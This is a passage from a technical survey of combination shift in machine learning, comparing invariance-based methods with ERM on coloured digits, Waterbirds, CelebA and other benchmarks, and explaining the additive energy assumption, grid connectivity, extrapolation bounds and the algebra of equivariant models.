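The invariance-based method has a lower mean than ERM in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On STEP, where ERM gets more than half the test digits wrong, CORAL gains 2.6 points, DANN and Fish each lose about 2, and IRM loses 7.6. Variation between runs could easily produce differences of this size. The task is solvable, since a method that learns its own augmentations exceeded 96% on every split.

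More training pairs helped much more than any penalty did. ERM's accuracy rose from 47% with the 15 pairs of STEP to 91% with the 25 pairs of RAND-0.5, although the arrangement of the pairs also changed. With 35 or 45 training pairs, ERM was already so accurate that the other methods could gain little.

AXIS doesn't fit the claim that gains are marginal. DANN's mean on AXIS is almost 26 points above ERM's, CORAL's is 16 points above and Fish's is 12. But these gains are uncertain, because there are only five runs and the standard deviations are above 12 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for DANN's gain runs from 7 to 44 points, and the intervals for CORAL and Fish include zero. DANN's gain is also the largest of 20 comparisons, so luck may have contributed. Fish's 11-point loss on RAND-0.5 is more certain, with an interval of about 5 to 18 points.

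Zhang and colleagues take the high variance as a sign that the learned features may still depend on colour. For the gain to be this large, DANN must have stopped well short of an exact match, because a network with exactly matched features could not even fit the AXIS training data, let alone classify 82% of the test digits correctly.

The layout of AXIS may explain why a partial match helped. Digits 1 to 9 occur only in red, so knowing that a digit is a 7 rather than a 4 reveals nothing about its colour. The domain penalty therefore pushes the network to blur the difference between zeros and other digits, but not the differences among 1 to 9. The red images also force the network to learn the shape of every digit. If the penalty removes some of the colour information, the remaining features may be enough to recognise a blue 7.

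The domain penalty conflicts more with learning the digits in STEP. Its 15 pairs have to cover ten digits, so at least five digits appear in only one colour. If 3s are always yellow and 5s always green, for example, any feature that separates 3s from 5s also separates yellow from green, and the penalty makes that distinction harder to learn. Colour also helps the network predict the label, because each colour leaves only three candidates. This explanation fits the two DANN results, but it is a guess. The paper doesn't report the strength of DANN's penalty or the accuracy of its domain classifier, which would show how closely the features matched.

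### Gains before and after a pair goes missing

The coloured-digit experiments show how the methods perform when pairs are missing, but not whether they would have worked with every pair present. Mahajan and colleagues compared IRM and VREx with ERM on several standard datasets, first with every pair in training and then with one pair removed from the training and validation data. All methods started from pretrained networks.

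In CelebA, the label is whether a person is blond and the domain is gender. In MetaShift, the label is cat or dog and the domain is indoors or outdoors. In MultiNLI, the label is how two pieces of text relate and the domain is whether they contain words such as negations. In CivilComments, the label is whether a comment is toxic and the domain is the demographic group it mentions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with all domain-label pairs and then with one missing. The second figure is averaged over the choice of missing pair.

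| | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 → 43.0 | 72.3 → 28.7 | 84.3 → 45.6 |
| CelebA | 52.0 → 39.0 | 67.7 → 40.1 | 89.0 → 49.2 |
| MetaShift | 63.0 → 60.5 | 69.3 → 55.8 | 75.3 → 59.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.0 → 7.5 | 54.3 → 8.1 | 69.7 → 4.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 → 55.9 | 60.3 → 53.5 | 63.3 → 57.5 |

With all pairs present, VREx is better than ERM on all five datasets, by 15 points on average. With one pair missing, its average advantage is 2 points. IRM drops from 3.5 points above ERM to almost 4 points below it.

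The theory roughly predicts this result, because VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains, and a missing domain-label pair contributes no loss. But the effect isn't limited to invariance-based methods, since group DRO lost its advantage on Waterbirds in the same way.

CelebA is the exception, since VREx keeps a 10-point lead there. The individual results show that this average combines large gains with a large loss:

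| Pair missing from CelebA | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 37.7 | 31.3 | 70.7 |
| Non-blond men | 86.7 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| Blond women | 4.0 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| Blond men | 27.7 | 28.7 | 30.3 |

VREx gains more than 30 points when either group of women is missing and loses 31 points when non-blond men are missing. Someone training a model will often know which pair is missing, but they can't measure whether the penalty will help or hurt without examples of that pair.

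Results on Waterbirds are similarly uneven. When waterbirds on land are missing from training, both methods improve on ERM's 38.3%, with VREx reaching 50.3% and IRM 48.0%. When waterbirds on water are missing, IRM's worst-group accuracy is 0.3%. Its accuracy averaged equally over the four groups is 51.3%, about what a model would get by labelling every bird a landbird. That label is correct for nearly all the training data, because the only waterbirds left are the 56 on land.

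These figures may understate what IRM and VREx can do. Mahajan and colleagues tried five random settings per method, and their published search ranges cover the learning rate, weight decay and batch size but not the strength of either method's penalty. A badly chosen penalty strength could account for some of IRM's worst results.

### Results from larger comparisons

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. The domain generalisation methods, which included IRM, DANN and a version of CORAL, gave limited improvements that varied by dataset. DANN was generally the best of them, but it was rarely much better than simple hand-designed augmentation.

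Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, reached a similar conclusion with 26 methods and over 100,000 models. They also combined shifts, for example by tying an object's shape to its colour while leaving some background colours out of training. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Controlled" covers five datasets in which the researchers created the shifts, and "real-world" covers three with natural shifts. CausIRL, tested in two versions, is another method that penalises differences between training samples.

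| | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (ResNet18) | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| CausIRL-M | 57.6 | 80.8 | 48.9 | 65.9 |
| CausIRL-C | 64.2 | 82.0 | 54.4 | 68.1 |

IRM scores below the plain network in every column. CausIRL-C always scores higher than the plain network, by 6.4 points on the real-world datasets with pretraining and by less than 2 points elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues list only one penalty schedule for IRM, so it might have done better with a different penalty strength. However, Wiles and colleagues tried four strengths and still found little benefit from methods of this kind.

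Only part of this evidence concerns missing pairs. Wiles and colleagues studied three shifts:

- **Unseen data shift** removes whole domains, such as all blue shapes, so it is domain shift.
- **Low-data drift** keeps only a few images from some domains. Some pairs may drop out as a result, but that isn't the aim.
- **Spurious correlation** comes closest to combination shift. Training uses all images from the correlated pairs, such as one colour for each shape, plus $N$ images in which shape and colour are independent.

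In the spurious-correlation setting, the number of missing pairs depends on $N$. The dSprites dataset, for example, has three shapes and three colours here, which gives nine pairs. The correlation covers three of them, so with $N = 1$ at least five pairs have no training images. With a larger $N$, every pair may be present. Wiles and colleagues exclude $N = 0$ because the training data would then not determine whether the model should predict shape or colour.

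In the large comparison, DANN and the related methods helped most under low-data drift and unseen data shift. The evidence for them was weakest under spurious correlation, which is the setting most like combination shift.

Jeon and colleagues also keep a few exceptions to each correlation, about 1% of the training images, which leaves many pairs empty when the dataset is small. Their correlated version of Shapes3D has four shapes, four values of the correlated attribute and only 65 images. One per cent of 65 is less than one image, so about 11 of the 16 pairs must be missing. The correlated version of dSprites has 1,091 images and therefore about 11 exceptions, which could cover all six pairs that break the correlation. The averages in the table combine these cases with whole missing domains and with uneven but complete data, so we can't tell from them how much a method gains on absent pairs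 alone.

They did find that spurious correlation was harder than the other shifts, and that adding a second or third shift to it hardly lowered accuracy further. But they made this comparison mainly on dSprites and CelebA, whose training sets are less likely to have empty cells than the Shapes3D training set.

Results also depend on which factor is the label. When Wiles and colleagues had models predict the colour of dSprites objects and held out some shapes instead, every method scored almost perfectly. Networks detect colour easily, so it is an easy label to predict. The task is harder when colour is the domain, as it is for the coloured digits, because networks then tend to use colour as a shortcut.

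### Labels seen in only one domain

The AXIS split has nine digits that occur in only one colour. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, call such labels "domain-linked" and labels that occur in several domains "domain-shared". They found that existing methods do much worse on domain-linked labels. They suggest this is partly because hiding the domain also removes features that identify the label, the conflict already described for DANN.

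Their own method, FOND, tries to learn from the shared labels which features survive a change of domain, and to use those features for the linked labels too. It minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_2 \,\big| L_{\text{linked}} - L_{\text{shared}} \big| .$$

The contrastive term pulls same-label images together in feature space and pushes different-label images apart. Kaai and colleagues want it to emphasise same-label images from different domains, which exist only for the shared labels, and different-label images from the same domain. In the printed formula, however, only the weight on the different-label images affects training. The weight on the same-label images is a constant factor inside a logarithm, so it changes the value of the loss but not its gradient.

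The last term penalises a gap between the average losses on linked and shared labels. Like VREx's penalty, it is zero when the network fits all the training data perfectly. The contrastive term can still shape the features then, because it compares the images directly instead of using the model's predictions.

Kaai and colleagues tested FOND on three image collections, each with four domains. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. VLCS combines four photographic datasets and has five kinds of object. OfficeHome has 65 kinds of household and office object in four styles. Kaai and colleagues made about a third or two thirds of the labels domain-shared. FOND and its variants improved on the existing methods by 2.9% on PACS, 20.3% on VLCS and 1.1% on OfficeHome. The method beat the others consistently only when enough labels were shared.

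This test doesn't isolate combination shift, because the test domain is always new as well. A model might see dogs only in photographs during training and then have to recognise them in sketches, without having seen a sketch of anything. The gains show that shared labels can help with linked ones, but not how well FOND would do when the domain and label are both familiar and only their pairing is new.

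### How model selection changes the verdict

Every method here has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the penalty strength and when to stop training. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Under combination shift, the result depends on whether that set contains the domain-label pairs missing from training.

If the validation set contains only the training pairs, its scores can't separate good models from bad ones. On AXIS, the rule that any colour other than red means 0 would score as well on that set as a model that identifies shape perfectly. Model selection may then choose a penalty strength that is useless for blue 7s, even if a better one was tried.

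A validation set that includes blue 7s solves this problem but changes the task. Although the model still doesn't train on them, whoever picks its settings learns which settings work on the missing pairs. The reported accuracy then no longer measures how well the method does when no labelled examples of those pairs are available.

This kind of selection also favours methods whose results vary more between runs. Suppose one used such a validation set to keep the best of each method's five AXIS runs. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so ERM would rise from 57% to about 71%, and DANN from 82% to about 97%. CORAL, which varies the most, would rise from 72% to about 93%, increasing its lead over ERM from 16 to 21 points. IRM varies less and would fall further behind. DANN and CORAL would then appear to nearly solve the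 task, with no change to the training data or the methods.

Zhang and colleagues report the mean of all five runs rather than the best one, but they don't describe a validation set or say how they chose the penalty strengths. Jeon and colleagues used validation data with the same distribution as the training data. So did Wiles and colleagues in most of their experiments.

Mahajan and colleagues used NICO++ with 23 of its 360 pairs missing from training. They selected models once with those 23 pairs in the validation set and once without them. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.3% both times. VREx reached 38.0% with the pairs and 37.3% without them, and IRM scored zero both times. IRM's average accuracy was also only 64%, against 85% for ERM, so its problems went well beyond the missing pairs.

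The conclusion about NICO++ therefore didn't depend on the validation set, but this was a weak test. The selection criterion was accuracy averaged equally over all pairs, and the 23 missing pairs made up only about 6% of that average. With five settings to choose from, such a small share would seldom change which one was selected. In a grid like AXIS, where 36 of 50 pairs are missing, the missing pairs would make up 72% of the average.

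Wiles and colleagues ran a related check on tumour images from several hospitals and on the iWildCam photographs. They selected models using validation data from either the training domains or new domains. Validating on new domains gave slightly better results for the tumour images, while validating on the training domains was better for iWildCam. The methods ranked similarly either way, but the check covered new hospitals and cameras, not new domain-label pairs.

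## Which missing pairs can be recovered at all?

Training data alone never determine how a model should treat a missing pair, which is why the colour rule could fit the three-digit example perfectly. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves a general version of this result for neural networks. When some test inputs lie outside the region that the training inputs cover, and a mild technical condition holds, two networks with only two layers each can give identical outputs on the training data and very different outputs on the test data.

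Recovering a missing pair therefore requires an assumption about how domain and label combine to produce an input. With a suitable assumption, the observed pairs can determine what a missing pair, such as blue 7s, looks like. Which missing pairs can be recovered this way depends on which pairs in the domain-label grid are observed.

### The additive energy assumption

Mahajan and colleagues assume that each factor contributes its own term to the log-density of the input. For an image $x$ with colour $c$ and digit $k$, this means

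$$-\log p(x \mid c, k) = E_1(x, c) + E_2(x, k) + \log Z(c, k).$$

The terms $E_1$ and $E_2$ are called energies, and a low energy means a good fit. $E_1(x, \text{blue})$ is low if the image looks blue, and $E_2(x, 7)$ is low if it looks like a 7. $Z(c,k)$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The energies can be almost any functions, but every image must have positive density under every pair.

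Adding energies works like a logical "and", because an image is likely only if it fits both the colour and the digit. The image itself need not be the sum of a colour picture and a digit picture. Several earlier theories made the stronger assumption that it is, under which each combination produces exactly one image. Mahajan and colleagues object that factors such as shape and colour are unlikely to combine by addition at any given pixel.

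They illustrate their assumption with four groups of points in a plane, which we can relabel as digits. Suppose each image is reduced to two measurements, hue and shape. Red 0s are normally distributed around (1, 1), blue 0s around (−1, 1), red 7s around (1, −1) and blue 7s around (−1, −1), all with variance 1 in each direction. The negative log-density is then half the squared distance from the group's centre, plus a constant. The squared distance is the sum of a hue term and a shape term, so the energies add.

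### Building a blue 7 from observed pairs

Red 7s and red 0s share the same colour energy. Subtracting one log-density from the other removes it and leaves the difference between a 7 and a 0. Adding that difference to the log-density of blue 0s gives

$$\log p(x \mid \text{blue}, 7) = \log p(x \mid \text{red}, 7) - \log p(x \mid \text{red}, 0) + \log p(x \mid \text{blue}, 0) + \text{constant}.$$

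The constant doesn't depend on the image, and the requirement that the density integrate to 1 fixes it.

We can check this in the two-measurement example at (−1, −1), the centre of the missing blue 7s. The squared distances to the centres of red 7s, red 0s and blue 0s are 4, 8 and 4, so their log-densities are −2, −4 and −2, leaving out a shared constant. Adding the log-densities for red 7s and blue 0s and subtracting the one for red 0s gives −2 − 2 + 4 = 0, the expected value at the centre of a group.

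Reconstructing the blue 7s changes the predicted label of an image at (−1, −1). If the three training groups are equally common, the best possible classifier for them labels this image a 0, with a probability of 53%. After we add the reconstructed blue 7s with the same weight as each other group, the best possible classifier labels it a 7, with a probability of 88%.

To find out which other pairs allow this, Mahajan and colleagues write each pair as a list of zeros and ones, with a single 1 for its domain and a single 1 for its label. Here is their Waterbirds example, with waterbirds on land missing from training:

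| Pair | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Weighted sum: waterbird on land | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The blue 7 works the same way, as red 7 minus red 0 plus blue 0. In general, write $\sigma(z)$ for the list that belongs to pair $z$. The discrete affine hull of the training pairs contains every pair $z'$ for which some weights $\alpha_z$ satisfy

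$$\sigma(z') = \sum_{z} \alpha_z\, \sigma(z) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{z} \alpha_z = 1,$$

where the sums run over the training pairs and weights may be negative.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that if the true and learned distributions both have additive energies and match on every training pair, they also match on every pair in the hull. On each training pair, the true and learned total energies can differ only by a constant. The total energy of a pair in the hull is a weighted sum of the training pairs' total energies, so the learned energy there is also correct up to a constant, which normalisation removes.

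The weights apply to log-densities, so the distribution of blue 7s need not be a weighted sum of the distributions of red 7s and blue 0s. VREx, by contrast, is based on the assumption that the test distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions.

### Connected and disconnected grids

With two factors, we can find the hull by linking any two training pairs that share a domain or a label. The training pairs then form one or more connected parts, and no domain or label occurs in more than one part. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the hull consists of exactly the pairs whose domain and label occur in the same part.

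To see why a part can be completed, suppose it contains blue in one pair and 7 in another. A path of links then leads from blue to 7. It might run through blue 0, red 0, red 3, green 3 and green 7. Giving these pairs alternating signs produces

$$\text{blue 7} = \text{blue 0} - \text{red 0} + \text{red 3} - \text{green 3} + \text{green 7}.$$

Everything except blue and 7 cancels, and the weights add up to 1. The same method works for a path of any length, once we drop pairs in the middle of a straight run.

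A weighted sum of training pairs can't produce a pair whose domain and label come from different parts. Each training pair has one domain and one label, both from the same part, so within each part the domain entries of any weighted sum have the same total as the label entries. If blue belongs to one part and 3 to another, a blue 3 would need a domain total of 1 and a label total of 0 in blue's part.

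Being outside the hull rules out this particular construction. A second proof shows that no other construction can succeed from the additive assumption alone. Take any function $a(x)$ of the image, add it to the energy of every colour in one part and subtract it from the energy of every digit in that part:

$$\big(E_1(x,c) + a(x)\big) + \big(E_2(x,k) - a(x)\big) = E_1(x,c) + E_2(x,k).$$

All pairs within the part keep their densities, so the model fits the training data exactly as well as before. But a pair that combines a colour from this part with a digit from another now has an extra $a(x)$ in its energy. Mahajan and colleagues choose these functions so that the energies of one such pair cancel and the model treats all its images as equally likely. (If pixel values have no upper limit, no such uniform density exists, but a milder change makes the same point.)

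### Which digits can be recovered?

Connecting 5 colours and 10 digits takes at least 14 pairs. The first pair connects one colour and one digit, and each further pair can connect at most one of the remaining 13 colours and digits. The AXIS split of Zhang and colleagues, which contains every digit in red and the digit zero in every colour, reaches this minimum. In a grid with colours as rows and digits as columns, each of the 36 missing pairs is the fourth corner of a rectangle whose other three corners lie in the red row or the zero column.

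A grid can have more training pairs than AXIS, but in two separate blocks. For example, red and yellow might occur only with the digits 0 to 4, and green, blue and purple only with 5 to 9.

| Training pairs | Number | Connected parts | Missing pairs determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS | 14 | 1 | 36 of 36 |
| Two blocks | 25 | 2 | 0 of 25 |
| Two blocks plus blue 3 | 26 | 1 | 24 of 24 |
| Two separate digits for each colour | 10 | 5 | 0 of 40 |

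Adding blue 3 to the two blocks makes every other missing pair recoverable, even a purple 1. Even without blue 3, the training data determine how well an image from a missing pair fits a 3 compared with a 1, up to a constant, because $a(x)$ cancels in the comparison, but not whether a blue image fits the digits 0 to 4 better than 5 to 9.

STEP has 15 pairs, one more than the minimum for a connected grid, but having three digits per colour doesn't guarantee that the grid is connected. If red and yellow both had 0, 1 and 2 and the other colours shared the remaining seven digits, the grid would be disconnected. It would be connected if red had 0, 1 and 2, yellow had 2, 3 and 4, and so on until purple had 8, 9 and 0. We therefore can't tell from the number of digits per colour whether the additive assumption determines the missing pairs.

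A strict diagonal, in which every shape has its own colour, is the worst case. No training pair is connected to any other, so the hull contains no new pairs. An additive model can fit the training data perfectly with all the information in the colour energies and flat shape energies, or the reverse. Wiles and colleagues excluded this case from their experiments. The chest X-rays have the same layout, with one source for each diagnosis. Adding COVID-19-negative patients from the online repository would connect that grid, and the additive assumption would then determine what X-rays of COVID-19 patients from the hospital look like.

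NICO++ has 6 domains, 60 labels and only 23 missing pairs. Splitting its grid into two disconnected parts, each with at least one domain and one label, would take at least 64 missing pairs. So if every label occurs in training, the grid is connected and all 23 missing pairs lie in the hull. A disconnected grid therefore does not explain ERM's worst-group accuracy of 35% on this dataset.

### How many pairs are enough?

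If both factors have $d$ values, the smallest connected grid has $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ pairs. With $m$ factors of $d$ values each, a hull that covers every combination needs at least $m(d-1) + 1$ of them. For five factors with ten values each, 46 well-chosen combinations out of 100,000 are enough.

Training data rarely arrive so well chosen, so Mahajan and colleagues also ask how many random combinations are enough. If each draw picks one of the $d^m$ combinations with equal probability, and repeats are allowed, then

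$$2cd\,(m + 1 + \ln d)$$

draws are enough with a probability of at least $1 - 1/c$. For the 100,000 combinations and a 90% guarantee ($c = 10$), that is about 1,660 draws.

Their separate proof for two factors, which gives a bound of $8cd \ln d$, shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the pairs drawn so far determine a block of $k$ domains by $k$ labels. A new draw adds a label to this block if it combines one of the $k$ domains with one of the other $d - k$ labels, which happens with probability $k(d-k)/d^2$. Growth is slow at the start, when the block contains few domains, and at the end, when few labels remain outside it. The expected waiting times add up to a total proportional to $d \ln d$.

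The bound is of little use for small grids. With two factors of ten values and the same 90% guarantee, the general formula requires about 1,060 draws from a grid of only 100 pairs, partly because the proof uses Markov's inequality, which needs only the average waiting time but gives loose guarantees. The missing pairs in real data also aren't random. If certain species live only near certain cameras, the data can contain many pairs and still form separate parts.

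With more than two factors, a connected set of combinations is still enough to recover the rest, but no longer necessary. Take three factors, each 0 or 1, and suppose training contains 000, 110, 101 and 011. No two of these differ in just one factor, so none are linked. Yet weighting the last three by ½ each and 000 by −½ produces 111, and similar weights produce the other missing combinations.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the two-factor case on artificial data with additive energies, using 10 to 50 values per factor. Their method, which builds the additive form into a classifier, reached roughly 90% accuracy on the first factor when trained on 20% of the pairs, within 10 percentage points of its accuracy with all pairs. The data satisfied the assumption by design, so the result shows that the method can work with finite samples, but not whether photographs have additive energies.

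### How large can the errors be?

The hull separates pairs that the training data determine from those they don't, assuming a perfect fit. Dong and Ma had earlier studied what happens when the fit is only approximate. Their models predict a number from two known features by adding a function of each:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2).$$

One example is predicting lightning storms from measurements such as rainfall and temperature. A model trained on the US west coast, where the rainy season is cold, might have to work on the east coast, where rainfall and temperature combine differently.

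For features with discrete values, they found that such models extrapolate when the grid of training pairs can't be rearranged into separate blocks, which is the same condition as being connected. If $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, their theorem bounds how much larger the mean squared difference between two additive models can be on $Q$ than on $P$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-g)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_P[(f-g)^2]} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\lambda_2}\, \max_v \frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}.$$

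Here $v$ runs over all values of either feature. The number $\lambda_2$ measures how strongly the grid is connected. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised signless Laplacian, a matrix built from the pair frequencies. It is zero if the grid splits into separate parts, and close to zero if only very rare pairs connect the parts.

We can apply this to AXIS if the two features are colour and digit, all 14 training pairs are equally frequent, and all 36 test pairs are equally frequent. Then $\lambda_2$ is about 0.15. The largest frequency ratio is 3.5, because blue makes up a fourteenth of the training data and a quarter of the test data. The bound is therefore about 46. A direct calculation gives a worst case of about 19, so a small training error can still become a large error on blue 7s.

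This result doesn't apply directly to an image classifier, which receives pixels and must infer the colour and digit from them. Mahajan and colleagues prove a theorem that covers images because it assumes the additive structure in the images' log-density. They also show that the hull describes exactly where additive functions like those of Dong and Ma extrapolate, including within the separate parts of a disconnected grid.

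### When domain and label interact

Blue 7s may have a feature that neither other blue digits nor other 7s have. The log-density then needs a third energy, $E_{12}(x, c, k)$, that depends on colour and digit together. The calculation for a blue 7 now misses the amount

$$E_{12}(x, \text{blue}, 7) - E_{12}(x, \text{red}, 7) + E_{12}(x, \text{red}, 0) - E_{12}(x, \text{blue}, 0),$$

and no training image gives any information about the first term.

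Snowshoe hares, for instance, are brown in summer and white in winter. If the season is the domain and the training photographs show red foxes in both seasons but hares only in summer, the grid is connected. The additive calculation adds the seasonal change in the fox photographs to the summer hares, so it wrongly predicts brown hares in the snow.

Such an interaction is detectable from training data only if the links between pairs form a loop, as when all four corners of a rectangle are present. AXIS has no loops, so almost any 14 image distributions could be written with additive energies, and a perfect fit is no evidence for the assumption. The same is true of Waterbirds with one group removed. Adding pairs to an already connected grid is therefore useful, because it makes the assumption testable.

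### Finite data and learned networks

The theorem about the hull requires the learned density of each training pair to be correct for every possible image. To reconstruct blue 7s, a model must accurately estimate how likely an image of a blue 7 is under the distributions of red 7s, red 0s and blue 0s. The training images give little information about these likelihoods because they are all red 7s, red 0s or blue 0s.

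In the two-measurement example, the density of red 7s at the centre of the blue 7s is about 14% of its peak, so some training points fall there. If the groups were three times as far apart, the density would be about 0.0000015% of the peak, and a realistic training set would have no points there. Cleanly separated colours are closer to the second case. Two networks with additive energies could then agree on all the training images and still disagree about blue 7s, which is the problem the assumption was meant to solve. Their predictions for blue 7s would depend on architecture and training, which the theorem does not cover.

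The theorem also treats a pair as either present or absent. A single photograph can connect two parts of a grid, but it isn't enough to estimate the distribution of images for that pair, and a wrong domain label can create a false connection. Longer paths also increase the error. If the log-densities had independent errors of equal size, the error for a blue 7 would be about 30% larger along the five-pair path than along the three-pair one.

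ERM doesn't use the additive form, so a connected grid doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. It got only 57% on AXIS, where the additive assumption would determine every missing pair, but 91% on the random split with 25 training pairs. That split is almost certainly connected too, because 25 random pairs that include every colour and every digit form a connected grid more than 99% of the time. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from something other than connectedness, such as the number of colours in which the network sees each digit.

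## What does equivariance require beyond invariance?

The additive assumption describes how likely each image is for each domain-label pair. We can also try to reach a missing pair by transforming images from other pairs. For example, we can get a blue 7 by recolouring a red 7 or reshaping a blue 0. An equivariant model's output changes to match each transformation, whereas an invariant model's output stays the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that invariance is "only half the story" under combination shift, and they use algebra to work out what else is required.

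### Actions, monoids and groups

The five colours can be arranged in a circle: red, yellow, green, blue, purple and back to red. The instruction "one colour forward" turns the name "red" into "yellow" and an image of a red 7 into the same image in yellow. An action is a rule that takes any instruction $a$ and any object $x$ and gives a changed object, written $a \cdot x$. The objects can be images, domains or labels.

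Two instructions in a row amount to a third, since one step round the circle followed by two more is the same as three steps. An action has to respect this composition, and it has to include an identity $e$ that changes nothing:

$$(ab) \cdot x = a \cdot (b \cdot x), \qquad e \cdot x = x .$$

A monoid is a set of instructions with an identity and an associative composition, so $(ab)c = a(bc)$. For example, the instructions "paint it red", "paint it yellow" and so on for all five colours, together with "leave it alone", form a monoid with six elements. When several colours are applied, the last one decides the result. No instruction undoes "paint it blue", because the digit's previous colour can't be recovered once it is blue.

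A group is a monoid in which every instruction has an inverse that undoes it. The steps round the colour circle form a group with five elements, from zero steps to four, and four steps undo one step. If 0 follows 9, the steps through the ten digits also form a group, with ten elements.

### The equivariance equation and the four conditions

Suppose a model $f$ predicts both the colour and the digit of an image. It is equivariant if

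$$f(a \cdot x) = a \cdot f(x)$$

for every instruction $a$ and every image $x$. On the left we change the image and then predict. On the right we predict and then change the prediction. If $x$ is a red 7 and $a$ is one colour forward, both sides should be "yellow, 7".

Invariance is the special case in which the action on the output does nothing, so $a \cdot f(x) = f(x)$ and the equation becomes $f(a \cdot x) = f(x)$.

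Now let $a$ stand for a change of colour and $b$ for a change of digit, and write $(a, b)$ for the instruction that does both. Split the model into a colour predictor $f_1$ and a digit predictor $f_2$. The equation then has two parts:

$$f_1((a,b) \cdot x) = a \cdot f_1(x), \qquad f_2((a,b) \cdot x) = b \cdot f_2(x) .$$

Setting $b$ or $a$ to the identity gives four conditions:

| | When only the colour changes | When only the digit changes |
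|---|---|---|
| Colour predictor | Follow: $f_1((a,e) \cdot x) = a \cdot f_1(x)$ | Ignore: $f_1((e,b) \cdot x) = f_1(x)$ |
| Digit predictor | Ignore: $f_2((a,e) \cdot x) = f_2(x)$ | Follow: $f_2((e,b) \cdot x) = b \cdot f_2(x)$ |

Together they imply the full equation, because any instruction $(a, b)$ is a change of colour followed by a change of digit.

Invariance-based methods target only the "ignore" conditions, and usually only the one for the digit predictor. A model that predicts 0 for every image meets that condition but fails the "follow" condition, because its prediction doesn't change when the digit changes from 0 to 1.

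The training labels would rule out such a model anyway. With a perfect recolouring tool, the "ignore" condition would be enough for predicting digits. Every digit occurs in some colour during training, so a digit predictor that is right on all the training images and gives the same prediction after recolouring is also right on every recoloured image. Methods such as DANN and IRM don't have this tool, and their penalties can fail to distinguish the colour rule in the three-digit example from the correct rule. A single recoloured 0 would distinguish them, because the colour rule's prediction would change from "0" to "2".

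The "follow" conditions matter most when the transformation itself has to be learned. A supposed recolouring that leaves every image unchanged would satisfy the digit predictor's "ignore" condition, but it would violate the colour predictor's "follow" condition, because the predicted colour would stay red when it should become yellow. Zhang and colleagues therefore turn all four conditions into loss functions for training the transformations and the classifier. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) combines the same two kinds of requirement in a system that answers questions about images.

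The equation alone doesn't determine the correct answer. With the digits arranged in a circle, a predictor that always answers three too high meets all four conditions, because its answer still moves one step when the digit does. Zhang and colleagues mention similar cases in binary classification, where the two labels can be swapped, and in regression, where every prediction can be off by the same amount. A few labelled images remove this ambiguity.

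### How the product structure reduces the work

The grid has five colour steps and ten digit steps, counting "change nothing" in each, so there are 50 combined instructions. Each one splits into a colour step and a digit step, so a model can learn 15 transformations instead of 50. In general, if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two sets of steps, the number of transformations to learn falls from $|A_1| \times |A_2|$ to at most $|A_1| + |A_2|$.

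The reduction in transformations grows with the number of factors. Shapes3D images vary in six factors, with 10, 10, 10, 8, 4 and 15 values. Using one transformation per value takes 57 transformations, compared with 480,000 for one per combination of values.

Some sets of instructions can also be generated by composing a smaller subset of them. Repeating "next colour" produces every colour step, so the whole grid needs only "next colour" and "next digit". *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) uses this approach for translations and rotations of images. A matrix $M$ represents the smallest shift, and its power $M^n$ represents a shift of $n$ steps. However, if a network has learned the single step imperfectly, repeating it can accumulate the errors.

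The product structure also requires changes to different factors to commute, which means that their order makes no difference:

$$(a, e)(e, b) = (a, b) = (e, b)(a, e) .$$

We can turn a red 0 from the AXIS split into a blue 7 by recolouring it to a blue 0 and then reshaping it, or by reshaping it into a red 7 and then recolouring it. Both routes pass through an observed pair and end at the same missing one, so we can check whether they agree without a real image of a blue 7. Changes within one factor, however, need not commute. In the painting example, the digit ends up whichever colour is painted last.

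Two routes can end at the same wrong image. Suppose the learned recolouring turns red 7s into blue 4s and red 4s into blue 7s, and the learned reshaping also treats blue 4s as blue 7s and vice versa. Starting from a red 0, both routes to a "blue 7" then end at the same blue 4. No algebraic law rules this out. To see why, let $h$ be the map that swaps blue 4s with blue 7s and leaves all other images alone. Replace every correct transformation $t$ by $h\,t\,h^{-1}$ and the correct classifier $f$ by $f h^{-1}$. The new transformations compose, invert and commute exactly as the old ones did, and the new classifier satisfies all four conditions for them. Nothing changes on the AXIS training images, but the new classifier labels every blue 7 as a 4.

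Equivariance therefore needs an assumption about the inputs, as the additive approach did. The assumption here is that a recolouring learned from zeros changes a 7 in the same way. This is very plausible for ink colour, but it fails for the snowshoe hares because of their winter coats.

A model can sometimes identify the transformation from data. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that a model can recover an unknown group action if samples that underwent the same action are marked as such. The result assumes sufficient variety in the data, which a grid with many missing pairs may not provide.

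### Two algebraic definitions of disentanglement

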